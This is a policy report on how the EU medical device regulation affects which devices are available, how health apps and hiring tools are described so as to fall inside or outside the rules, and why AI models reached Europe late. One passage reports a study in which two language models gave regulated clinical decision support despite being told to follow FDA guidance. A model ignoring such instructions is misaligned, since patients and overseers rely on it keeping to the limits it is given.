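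Other devices face a notified body for the first time. Under the directives, manufacturers of the lowest-risk products could mostly declare for themselves that they met the rules, and the MDR moved some of those products, including much medical software, into higher classes. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025) put a number on this. At the end of October 2024, the 161 manufacturers it surveyed had about 212,500 legacy devices on the market. They expected 11% of them to move up a class and need a notified body for the first time. (The survey counted catalogue numbers, so ten sizes of one bone screw can count as ten devices.)

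### From too few notified bodies to enough

The queue that certifiers feared before the 2023 extension did form. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 designated notified bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 52 in 2025. According to the Commission's evaluation, a typical applicant took 1,022 days to obtain a designation, although the most recent ones took 745.

In April 2022, 25,034 certificates were valid under the old directives. Notified bodies had issued 10,554 MDR certificates by October 2024, 42% of the old total, and 17,507 by October 2025, or 70%. The Commission's evaluation describes the 2024 figure as comparable to the old total, which is generous. If notified bodies kept issuing about 7,000 certificates a year, as they did between those two dates, they would match the old total around the end of 2026, a year before the first of the final deadlines for legacy devices.

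The number of certificates could match the old total even if some devices had disappeared, because one certificate can cover a single implant or hundreds of catalogue numbers, and some certificates go to new products. The count does suggest that a manufacturer who discontinues a device today is less likely to be doing so because no notified body has time to certify it. The Commission reports that manufacturers and others no longer see notified bodies' capacity as a main problem for medical devices, though it is less sure about diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation.

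### How long a certificate takes and what it costs

The newest figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey of 152 device manufacturers with data to October 2025. Of these, 44% took six to twelve months to prepare an application, and 39% took longer. For 42%, more than three months then passed before the notified body signed an agreement to assess the device.

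Notified bodies and manufacturers give different figures for how long the assessment itself takes. When a certificate covers both the quality system and the product, 53% of notified bodies report an average of 13 to 18 months, while 54% of manufacturers report 19 months or more. Both could be right, because a survey counts a large notified body once even though hundreds of manufacturers may be waiting for it. Team-NB's figures show that two of its members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 of the 41 had issued fewer than 300. If the large ones are slower, the typical manufacturer waits longer than the typical notified body reports.

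In the survey with data to October 2024, manufacturers and notified bodies each attributed slightly more than half of the time certification takes to the other (55% and 56% respectively). About 71% of notified bodies told the Commission's researchers that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. A manufacturer will probably need two to three years from starting to write the application to receiving the certificate.

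Estimates of the cost differ much more than estimates of the time.

| Item | Commission's evaluation, average | October 2025 survey, average | October 2025 survey, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evaluation, highest-risk class | About €250,000 | €77,000 | €50,000 |
| Certificate for the quality system, total cost | €883,000 | €89,000 | €50,000 |
| Notified body's fees for that certificate | €49,000 | €57,000 | €32,500 |
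| Certificate for a product, total cost | €386,000 | €195,000 | €100,000 |
| Notified body's fees for that certificate | €68,000 | €84,000 | €50,000 |

The fees are roughly the same in both sources, so the difference is in what manufacturers spend internally on staff, documents and clinical data. The evaluation's totals are meant to include all of that spending. The October 2025 survey may have captured less of it, and for quality-system certificates it excluded answers above €1 million. A few very expensive cases also raise the averages, which is why the medians are so much lower. There is no reliable figure for internal spending, the largest part of the cost, and outsiders can't check what a firm reports.

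Even the low estimates are enough to explain why manufacturers would withdraw products with small sales first. The median product certificate costs €100,000 to obtain and €30,000 a year to maintain, or about €50,000 a year over five years. That adds €1 to the cost of each catheter if hospitals buy 50,000 a year, and €100 if they buy 500. A manufacturer can spread the cost over several products by putting them under one certificate, but only if they are similar.

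### What manufacturers say they have stopped selling

Most of the evidence on withdrawals comes from surveys of manufacturers, which had different funders and different questions. The Austrian institute and two consultancies surveyed manufacturers for the Commission. MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, ran surveys in 2022 and 2024, which the Commission's evaluation cites. BVMed's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025) reports a survey that four German industry bodies ran in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. These bodies say they wanted evidence to support a revision of the rules.

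| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedTech Europe, 2022 | Manufacturers | Plans | More than half planned to reduce their product range |
| MedTech Europe, 2024 | Manufacturers | Plans for orphan devices | 52% intended to move them to the MDR, 29% planned to move none |
| Austrian National Public Health Institute, data to October 2024 | 161 device manufacturers | Completed withdrawals since 2021 | 78 had stopped supplying some devices |
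| Austrian National Public Health Institute, data to October 2025 | 152 device manufacturers | Completed withdrawals since 2021 | 73 had stopped supplying some devices |
| BVMed, summer 2025 | 245 manufacturers, 209 of them based in Germany | Completed withdrawals of orphan devices | 14 of 22 makers had discontinued some |
| BVMed, summer 2025 | The same manufacturers | Launches | 40% no longer launch innovations in the EU |

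Manufacturers' plans are the weakest evidence, because those who answered in 2022 expected deadlines that legislators moved the following year. The 48% who had stopped supplying at least one product by 2024 include cases of ordinary turnover, so the similarity to the "more than half" in 2022 doesn't show that the plans were carried out.

The two surveys for the Commission asked manufacturers why they had dropped devices and let them choose several reasons.

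| Reason | October 2024 (78 manufacturers) | October 2025 (73 manufacturers) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue does not justify the cost of approval under the MDR | 61 | 46 |
| Low sales | 31 | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 | 19 |
| A new or updated product will replace it | 19 | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 18 | 14 |
| Recalls or safety concerns | 1 | 1 |

If we count only manufacturers who named the cost of approval, the share that withdrew something partly because of the MDR falls from 48% to 38% of all respondents in the first survey and to 30% in the second. Both shares are still large, and they fit the argument that fixed costs remove products with small sales, although low sales are a reason to drop a product under any law.

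Neither survey reports how many devices these companies withdrew, so a company that dropped one outdated dressing counts the same as one that dropped half its catalogue. The category discontinued most often combines equipment, accessories and software, but products in it are also among those that respondents most often make. The answers therefore can't show which kind of device the MDR affected most.

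In both surveys, 48% of manufacturers had withdrawn at least one device. The question covers all withdrawals since 2021, so the share could rise but should not fall if the same companies answered both times. The unchanged share suggests that few additional manufacturers began withdrawing devices in the year to October 2025, but the evidence is weak because the samples differ. Only 57% of the companies in the later survey were sure that they had answered an earlier one. The share also would not change if companies that had already withdrawn one device withdrew more.

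Neither sample is random. The questionnaire went out through authorities, trade associations and LinkedIn, so the response rate is unknown. The later sample accounts for about 4% of all MDR applications. Companies that have closed are missing, as they are from the survey of app developers.

### Did these devices fail, or did nobody apply?

In the October 2025 survey, notified bodies had refused an application from only three of the 152 manufacturers. In 55% of the 1,149 refusals analysed in the Commission's evaluation, the manufacturer had applied to a notified body that lacked the authority to assess that type of product. Another 16% of the applications were incomplete, and 13% put the product in the wrong class or category.

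Most of the missing devices probably never reached an assessor. This supports the manufacturers' account that cost drove their decisions, but it doesn't prove that the devices were safe. Approval costs include gathering clinical data, so a device is expensive to approve if nobody has collected good data on it. In the October 2025 survey, one manufacturer said it didn't have enough clinical data on its absorbable bone screws and plates to cover every combination of condition, patient group and operation, and that the necessary studies would cost too much relative to the revenue. The product surgeons lost may have been good, or it may have had weaknesses that no study had looked for.

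The regulation's safety benefit is just as hard to measure. The Commission found no major safety crisis under the new rules, but it had no estimate of how many incidents the rules had prevented. Most devices in use during those years were legacy products still under their old approvals, so there is little evidence yet of how much the new certificates improve patient safety.

### Orphan devices

The loss of a device matters most when nothing can replace it. EU guidance from 2024 defines an orphan device as one intended for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people in the EU a year. The alternatives must also be insufficient, or the device must be expected to offer a clinical benefit over them.

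Survey results on orphan devices seem to differ widely. BVMed reports that 64% of orphan-device makers had discontinued some of these devices because of the MDR or the regulation on diagnostic tests. In the survey for the Commission with data to October 2024, only 12% of manufacturers that had withdrawn something said the withdrawals affected orphan or niche devices or uses.

Most of the gap comes from the different denominators. BVMed divides 14 manufacturers by the 22 that make or have made orphan devices. The Austrian institute divides nine by the 78 that had withdrawn any device, most of which may never have made an orphan product. Dividing by all respondents gives almost identical results, 5.7% (14 of 245) for BVMed and 5.6% (nine of 161) for the Austrian institute. In the October 2025 survey, the share was 3.3% (five of 152).

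These figures suggest that discontinuing orphan devices is uncommon among manufacturers as a whole but may be common among the few that make them. The evidence for those few comes from 22 companies, and companies that had discontinued a device had more reason to respond. Even a single withdrawal can be serious, because an orphan device may have only one or two suppliers in Europe.

MedTech Europe's 2024 survey points to further losses, since 29% of manufacturers planned to move none of their orphan devices to the MDR. Manufacturers can still change these plans, especially with help from regulators. The Commission now funds grants for orphan devices, and the European Medicines Agency runs a pilot programme that advises their developers. Guidance from 2024 also explains how to evaluate a device when there are too few patients for a large study.

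### Innovations that launch elsewhere

BVMed's survey found that 40% of manufacturers no longer launch innovations in the EU, but this finding is about new products kept off the market rather than existing ones withdrawn from it. More than half of this group launch their innovations in other markets instead, most often the United States. The rest may have delayed or abandoned them. The survey doesn't count the innovations, so a company that held back one product counts as much as a company that held back all of them. It also doesn't compare its results with an earlier period, when companies may have launched first in the United States for other reasons.

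The finding is consistent with what other groups told the Commission. They described the American approval system as faster, more predictable and cheaper for small companies. Before the MDR, however, patients in the EU could get some complex devices several years before patients in the United States, sometimes on evidence that later proved insufficient.

In BVMed's survey, 22% of companies had applied for fewer patents since the new rules and 4% for more. Yet the Commission's evaluation reports that applications for medical technology patents rose by 19% between 2017 and 2024. Applications from smaller European firms may still have fallen, and patents don't show whether Europeans can buy the inventions.

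The October 2025 survey gives a rough measure of which devices reach the market. The certificates of 86 manufacturers covered 49,671 devices. Of these, 6% had never been on the EU market under the older rules or needed certification for the first time. The manufacturers described 16 devices as novel and four as breakthroughs. Notified bodies have evidently spent most of their effort re-approving old products. Without an earlier count, we can't tell whether fewer new devices are arriving than before 2021.

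### What doctors report, especially about children

Manufacturers gain from lighter rules, so doctors' reports are a useful check on their claims. Cardiologists first warned European regulators about disappearing products in October 2021, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Revising the EU Medical Device Regulation*. The society then worked with the BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical societies, on a survey that asked clinicians whether devices they used had left the market.

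According to the European Society of Cardiology's *European cardiologists call for urgent action to prevent medical device shortages*, cardiologists from 21 EU countries gave 41% of the survey responses. Of these cardiologists, 49% had experienced problems with device availability since the MDR was enacted. The society's later recommendations report the 49% for all respondents, but the original press release, which Medical Xpress (2022) reprinted, applies it only to the cardiologists.

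The survey is better evidence of harm to patients than of what caused it. In the survey, 45% of clinicians said an alternative device was not as effective as the old one. But many didn't know why the old device was no longer available, because neither the hospital nor the manufacturer had told them. Some manufacturers had given only "MDR" as the reason. The period also includes the pandemic, which interrupted supplies of many devices, and doctors who had lost a device were more likely to respond.

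The Rashkind balloon catheter, developed in 1966, lets doctors open a passage between the upper chambers of a newborn's heart. A paper described by Medical Xpress (October 2022) reported that several such balloons had once been sold in Europe but only one was left. It might disappear the following year, and doctors could then no longer perform the procedure. The number of remaining suppliers doesn't show why the others left. Damien Kenny, a consultant at Children's Health Ireland, said that withdrawals were already limiting some treatments for children with heart disease (IrishHealthPro).

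Children's cardiology is also the field where doctors' use of devices differs most from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Such off-label use occurred in 63% of patients and 99% of stent implantations, according to slides by the paediatric cardiologist Gewillig (2024). Manufacturers design most stents for adults, and doctors adapt them for children because nothing else exists.

This may explain why doctors report serious gaps while few manufacturers report dropping orphan devices. Suppose a manufacturer withdraws an old stent for adult arteries because a newer model has replaced it. Adults can use the newer model, but children lose a treatment if their cardiologists had been using the old stent because no other came in the right size. The manufacturer never intended the stent for children, so it would truthfully answer that it had withdrawn no orphan device.

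The MDR can also lead a manufacturer to narrow a device's stated purpose instead of withdrawing it. Every stated use needs clinical evidence, and evidence on children is slow and expensive to collect. A company can save money by removing children from the stated purpose when it renews the certificate. The device stays on sale, and doctors may keep using it on children, outside its stated purpose. The surveys for the Commission combined orphan devices and orphan uses in one question, so they don't reveal how often this happens.

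### Rising sales and missing devices

The Commission's evaluation concludes that some devices, particularly niche and innovative ones, have become less available, but that nobody can yet credibly estimate how far the regulations alone have affected availability. The evidence for the decline is mainly testimony from manufacturers, doctors and hospitals, much of it from groups that want the law changed. Such testimony can indicate that devices are disappearing, but not how many have gone or how many would have gone anyway.

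Two figures in the evaluation seem to be evidence against a large loss of devices. The European market for medical devices grew by an average of 6% a year over the past decade, according to MedTech Europe. Since January 2025, manufacturers have also had to warn authorities before any interruption of supply that could endanger patients or public health, and they had sent only about 40 such notices by the time of the evaluation.

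Sales growth is a poor measure of how many different products are on the market. In a hypothetical market of 100 devices, 20 common ones each bring in €4.9 million a year and 80 niche ones each bring in €25,000, for a total of €100 million. If sales of the common devices rise by 7% the next year and half of the niche devices disappear, the market still grows by almost 6%, to €105.9 million, despite losing 40% of its products. The loss of a device can even increase total sales if hospitals switch to a more expensive one. The actual 6% figure is also an average over ten years, about half of them before the MDR applied, and it includes the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

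The 40 notices are more relevant, and they are evidence against a sudden mass withdrawal in 2025. About a third of them concerned devices with no alternative. But the duty to notify doesn't cover withdrawals that endanger nobody, and it began too late to cover devices that left the market between 2021 and 2024. Some manufacturers may also not know about the duty, or may not notify because they judge that a doctor can find a substitute.

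The problem appears to be larger than 40 notices. National authorities can allow a device without the normal certificate if patients need it, and according to the evaluation they had done so 750 times under the MDR. These exceptions covered fewer than 750 devices, because several countries often granted one for the same product. Some probably concerned emergency equipment during the pandemic. Still, authorities would have had little reason to grant so many if the ordinary procedure had kept every necessary device available.

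Hospital shortages are easier to document than withdrawals but harder to attribute to the law. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals had faced shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of hospital pharmacists reported them. But a broken machine or a blocked shipping route can also cause a shortage, and three quarters of the companies in BVMed's survey reported disrupted supply chains over the past five years. A better test of the law's effect would compare, over time, old devices that needed a new certificate with old devices that manufacturers could still approve themselves.

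The EU is only now building the list that such a test requires. The Commission requires manufacturers to use the device register in EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices, from 28 May 2026. The register starts too late to capture withdrawals from the first five years, but many decisions about whether to withdraw devices are still open. In October 2025, 38% of the manufacturers in the Austrian institute's survey had MDR certificates for no more than a tenth of the products they planned to keep.

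## Do makers and users of software describe it so as to stay outside the rules?

Surveys of device manufacturers count products that left the market, but not an app that its developer kept selling in Europe as a wellness product. Some developers call their software educational, or a reference work, and conclude that the rules for medical devices don't apply to it. In New York, most of the employers that answered researchers' emails said a law on automated hiring tools didn't cover them. These studies looked at products and employers at one moment, not before and after a deadline, so they can show that software is outside the rules, but rarely that anyone reworded a description to get it there.

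### How Rule 11 moved software into higher classes

EU law sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III as the risk rises. The maker of a Class I app can certify it alone, while an app in any higher class needs a notified body. Under the old directives most medical apps were in Class I, according to BfArM's *Guidance on Medical Apps*. (BfArM is Germany's regulator for medicines and medical devices.)

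The MDR introduced a rule specifically for software, Rule 11:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
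- All other medical software is in Class I.

Class I still contains medical apps, although some commentators concluded that it was now empty because nearly every such app provides information that someone could use in a decision. Elunurm (2023), in *mHealth application as a class I medical device*, a master's thesis from Tallinn, examined apps that manufacturers had registered in Class I under the new rules. Most were for patients only and aimed to alleviate a condition, often through digital sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Apps that monitored patients at home or analysed data for a clinician usually belonged in a higher class. These findings reflect the manufacturers' own classifications, which no notified body checks for Class I apps and which an authority might dispute.

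A developer has good reason to want its app in Class I, or in no class at all, because higher classes require a certificate, which is expensive and, for an app that contains AI, brings high-risk status under the AI Act. Developers of older Class I apps that moved up a class had until May 2024 to decide whether to apply to a notified body. Only those that applied can keep selling their apps until the end of 2028.

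### One symptom app, two descriptions

An imaginary app asks users about their headaches and ranks the possible causes by likelihood. Its developer could advertise it with the line "Find out what is causing your headaches and whether you need a doctor." That line describes a diagnostic purpose, so the app is in at least Class IIa. It could be in a higher class because it might wrongly reassure a user who is having a stroke. The developer would need clinical evidence that the ranking is accurate.

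The developer could instead write "Learn about headaches with articles chosen for you." The program would still rank the same causes, but the ranking would only decide which article appears first. If an authority accepted this description, the app would count as a health encyclopaedia and fall outside the MDR.

BfArM, Germany's medical device regulator, probably wouldn't accept a developer's description of a symptom-matching app as a search tool, because matching a person's symptoms to illnesses is more than search. BfArM's guidance doesn't treat storage, communication or simple search as signs of a medical device, but it does treat almost any other processing of data as one. It also treats words such as "analyse", "calculate", "detect", "interpret" and "measure" in the description of a function as signs.

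Software for a wristband that reads the wearer's pulse has more room for honest variation. The table applies Rule 11 to four possible descriptions.

| Description | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Shows your pulse while you run | Not a medical device |
| Guides people with an anxiety disorder through calming exercises | Medical device, possibly Class I |
| Records heart patients' pulse at home for routine check-ups | Class IIa |
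| Warns of dangerous changes in heart patients' pulse | Class IIb |

All four cases use the same sensor, but the software may differ. If the warnings stay switched on, replacing the last description with the first changes only the wording.

### Why a disclaimer is not enough

Many developers write "This is not a medical device" on the app store page. BfArM disregards such a statement if the labelling, instructions or promotional material states or implies a medical purpose. If the headache app's website promises to find the cause of a user's pain, the disclaimer in the store has no effect.

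BfArM wrote this guidance under the old directives, so its advice on risk classes is out of date. Its position on disclaimers should still hold, because it rests on the legal definition of intended purpose, which has hardly changed.

The disclaimer rule works against developers who contradict themselves but is much less effective against those who consistently avoid medical claims. BfArM says that apps for sport, fitness, well-being or nutrition are generally not medical devices if the manufacturer claims no medical purpose. For hospital software that archives scans, BfArM also counts a manufacturer's statement that the software is only for storing pictures, not for diagnosis, towards leaving it unregulated. A developer who keeps every medical claim off the website, the manual and the store page therefore has a real chance of staying outside the rules, provided the software's functions fit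 the description.

The EU's guidance became more demanding in June 2025. It calls for a precise, unambiguous purpose for each medical function of a piece of software, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025). App platforms that acquire medical apps before supplying them also have to check for the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The guidance recommends a separate "Medical Device" category in app stores so that users can tell certified products from wellness apps.

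### What studies of health apps have counted

Very few health apps advertise themselves as regulated products. *Relevance of Trust Marks and CE Labels in German-Language Store Descriptions* searched the descriptions of 8,767 health and medical apps in Apple's German store before the MDR applied. Only five mentioned a health-related label or quality seal. *Value in app store metadata and user reviews* looked at 1,187 apps about Parkinson's disease and dementia, which are more likely to have a medical purpose. Of these, 26 (about 2%) claimed to have medical device certification.

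Neither figure measures avoidance, because a certified app may not mention its certificate in the store, and many of the other apps, such as a diary for relatives or a guide to local support groups, may not need one. *Can Apple and Google continue as health app gatekeepers* points out that public store data don't show what proportion of health apps are registered as devices, or should be. To find out, a researcher would have to test what each app does and compare the result with the register. Elunurm cites a 2021 study by Pashkov and others that found apps in both big stores that could count as medical devices but had never gone through any conformity procedure. This is closer to the evidence needed, but it doesn't show why the developers hadn't complied.

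*CE Accreditation and Barriers to CE Marking of Pediatric Drug Calculators* surveyed developers of apps that calculate doses of medicine for children, where an error can be fatal. Of the 59 developers contacted, 20 replied, and none of their apps had a CE mark.

The most common reason, given by eight of the 20, was that the app was not a medical device. Two developers said their apps were meant as reference or educational tools for clinicians, not as decision aids. The licence terms of the apps in the sample often included the same disclaimer. Others said their apps functioned like digital documents or books.

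BfArM's guidance makes almost exactly this distinction. An app that reproduces a dosing table, from which the doctor reads off the dose, is like a book, whereas calculating the dose is a sign that an app is a medical device. A developer who honestly thinks of a calculator as a faster table could easily get this wrong, but one who knows the rule could use the same description to avoid it, and we can't tell from the answers which is happening.

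Two developers replied that they understood their apps were Class I devices under the old directives but sold them without the mark anyway, which is noncompliance rather than the use of a description to avoid the rules. Another two had tried to get the mark and failed. Only three of the 20 developers were based in the European Economic Area, so some of the rest may have written "educational" with American law or a lawsuit in mind. Because two thirds of the developers did not reply, the 40% who denied having a device is not a reliable estimate for dose calculators, let alone for health apps in general.

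### Chatbots that give medical advice

The gap between stated and actual use is widest for general-purpose chatbots. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, their providers say people should not use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Language models suit both regulated and unregulated work. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) list clinical guidance, diagnosis and note-taking among the uses of health applications built on these models.

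A language model may not stay within the rules even when instructed to. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular models against US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criteria. Both readily gave the kind of decision support that would make software a medical device, even when instructed to follow the FDA's guidance. Newer models may behave differently, and the experiment did not examine the providers' motives. A company that builds a chatbot for every kind of question has a plausible reason to call it general-purpose, and general-purpose software is not a device under the MDR.

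Customised chatbots are different because someone has chosen a health role for them. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* found more than 1,000 health-related chatbots in OpenAI's public store of customised versions of ChatGPT. More than half had the title of a healthcare profession in their name or description. None was approved as a medical device in the United States, the EU or Australia.

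Some chatbots with clinicians' titles probably need no approval, for example if they only help students revise. But a clinician's title is evidence of a medical purpose, so a maker carefully avoiding regulation would leave it out. Ignorance of the law, or confidence that nobody will enforce it, explains these titles better than an attempt to avoid regulation does.

### When developers want to be regulated

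Device status can also bring in money. German doctors can prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. Only medical devices qualify. A developer who sells a depression app as a wellness product saves the cost of certification but can't join the scheme.

Suppose certifying an app costs its developer €50,000 a year, and prescriptions would bring in €400,000 a year after other costs. If the same app would earn €100,000 a year from private customers as a wellness product, the developer is €250,000 a year better off with the certificate. If doctors would seldom prescribe the app, the developer would earn more by selling it as a wellness product.

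Developers in the scheme still have a reason to argue for a lower class. GAIA, a Hamburg company with eight prescription apps in Germany, did so in a letter to the German health ministry, *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a new Rule 11 that makes Class I the default for medical software. GAIA argued that the exceptions leave nothing in Class I. It listed nine combinations of what software does and how serious the situation is, from informing care in a non-serious situation to treating or diagnosing in a critical one, and said the proposal puts them all in Class IIa or higher. GAIA's own wording would put three of them in Class I.

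GAIA would save money if legislators agreed, but anyone can check its reading against the proposed text, which assigns every non-serious situation to Class IIa. The company is openly trying to change the rule, and it wants its products to remain medical devices.

### Slow answers to borderline cases

Authorities have a weak record of settling what counts as a device. In the European Commission's evaluation, 148 of the 1,149 refusals were due to mistakes over a product's status or class. Most of those manufacturers were probably confused rather than evasive, because they had applied for a certificate. A developer who calls a diagnostic app a wellness product doesn't apply for one, so the refusals don't include such cases.

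When national authorities disagree about a borderline product, they can consult each other through the informal Helsinki procedure, which has taken 347 days on average. The Commission blames a shortage of staff and the lack of a binding outcome, which gives countries little reason to take part. The MDR also contains formal EU-level procedures for deciding whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to, but nobody has used them.

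A delay of nearly a year matters more for software than for a hip implant. If a national authority waits for the others to agree before it acts, the headache app can stay on sale described as an encyclopaedia, and the developer may release several new versions in the meantime.

Disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies over a device's class produced only 23 national decisions under the MDR, in nine countries. Under the old directives, authorities in 11 countries reported 167 between 2014 and 2021. The Commission warns that the lower number does not necessarily mean the law has become clearer, because manufacturers may have found disputes too slow or too expensive.

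### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 lets the user of the software, rather than its maker, decide whether the rules apply. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

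The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rules, that means one of three things:

- The employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone.
- The employer gives the score more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the score to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

Companies are essentially left to apply this test to themselves, as Consumer Reports explains in *New Research*. Two employers can use the same program, and the law may cover only one of them. An employer that gives the program's score a weight of 40% and two human assessments 30% each needs an audit, but one that gives the score 32% and each human assessment 34% doesn't, even though the two would often choose the same people.

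For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the searches had missed anything.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
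|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it can't represent warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Still, public disclosure did not increase quickly afterward. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced list contained reports from 25 companies, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

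### Why a missing audit does not prove avoidance

Outsiders may find no published audit from an employer because it doesn't use such a tool, hasn't heard of the law or is still looking for an auditor. The employer may also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to it, or it may have an audit that it keeps secret or has put where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are required to.

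Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those 23 may have no automated tools, so the figure may overstate how many employers described their software in a way that kept them outside the law.

Some companies also seem to avoid the rules in another way, by withholding unfavourable audits. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

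Those clients had accepted that the law covered them, but they hid their results. The law doesn't prohibit biased tools, but a bad ratio on a company's website could help someone who sues the company for discrimination. Such a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing, which is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day after that, or at most about $547,500 a year.

Other employers seem to have been unsure. One published an audit with a long statement that the law did not cover its tool. Several announced that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, apparently believing that this exempted them. It doesn't, because the law also covers a score that counts for more than any other criterion.

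At least one employer changed its hiring practice. It told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for New York jobs. The employer, rather than the seller, withheld the tools, so candidates for those jobs did not face them at all.

Rewording is the hardest response to document. An employer could write in its hiring policy that the score is one factor among several, while its recruiters keep calling the top-ranked applicants. Its policy would look the same as that of an employer whose recruiters read every application. Several companies told their adviser, named only as White in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, that people were involved enough in their decisions to make an audit unnecessary. They dropped their audit plans after the city's final rules of April 2023 clarified how much weight a score must carry before an audit is required. These companies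 may have changed neither their conduct nor their descriptions, since the city had changed the scope of the rules in a way that left them outside it.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

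Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had picked those companies because they had already published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore concern matters such as audit quality or the auditor's independence. The review could not have caught an employer that wrongly claimed to be outside the law, because such an employer would not have published an audit.

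Complaints were also unlikely to expose non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was to be expected when so few complaints got through.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers help with bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, report that the city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Unlike a published policy, a demonstration could show whether recruiters see a ranked list and how they use it. But the city declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, citing limited resources.

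WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use before the department asks.

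## What AI companies have done in response to the AI Act

Since 2024, AI companies have kept several well-known products out of Europe or launched them there months late. They have mostly blamed the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large platforms. They have cited the AI Act much less often, but its heaviest duties have not begun, and the European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026.

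### How often models reached Europe late

The most systematic evidence is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

Those shares amount to about 41 and 26 releases. Their sum is close to the 68 cases the researchers examined for a cause, so a model that was late in both places seems to count as two cases. The researchers tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 cases. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the most common regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong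 evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release.

The researchers worked from public sources. A company that blames regulators for an unfinished product could therefore push the figure of 56 too high.

The UK is a useful comparison because it has nearly the same data protection law as the EU but no AI Act. If every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU for the same reason, EU-only laws could explain at most about 15 of the 41 EU cases. GovAI attributes the gap mainly to the EU's tougher enforcement of data protection law and to EU regulators taking longer to explain how that law applies to language models. The comparison is imperfect because an EU law might also lead a company that treats Europe as one region to skip the UK.

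Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied throughout those months but were not yet enforced, and they did not lead the companies to withhold any of these models.

Most of the delays also had little effect on Europeans' access to the best available model. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version while it was the highest-ranked model, though European developers could build on it from the first day. Meta had the worst record of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

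*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study and wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. He attributes the delays mainly to the GDPR, which he says sometimes led companies to postpone models and sometimes to withhold them entirely.

GovAI counted models but not the products that companies build on them, so its figures leave out Apple's delays and the hiring and medical software that the AI Act regulates most heavily.

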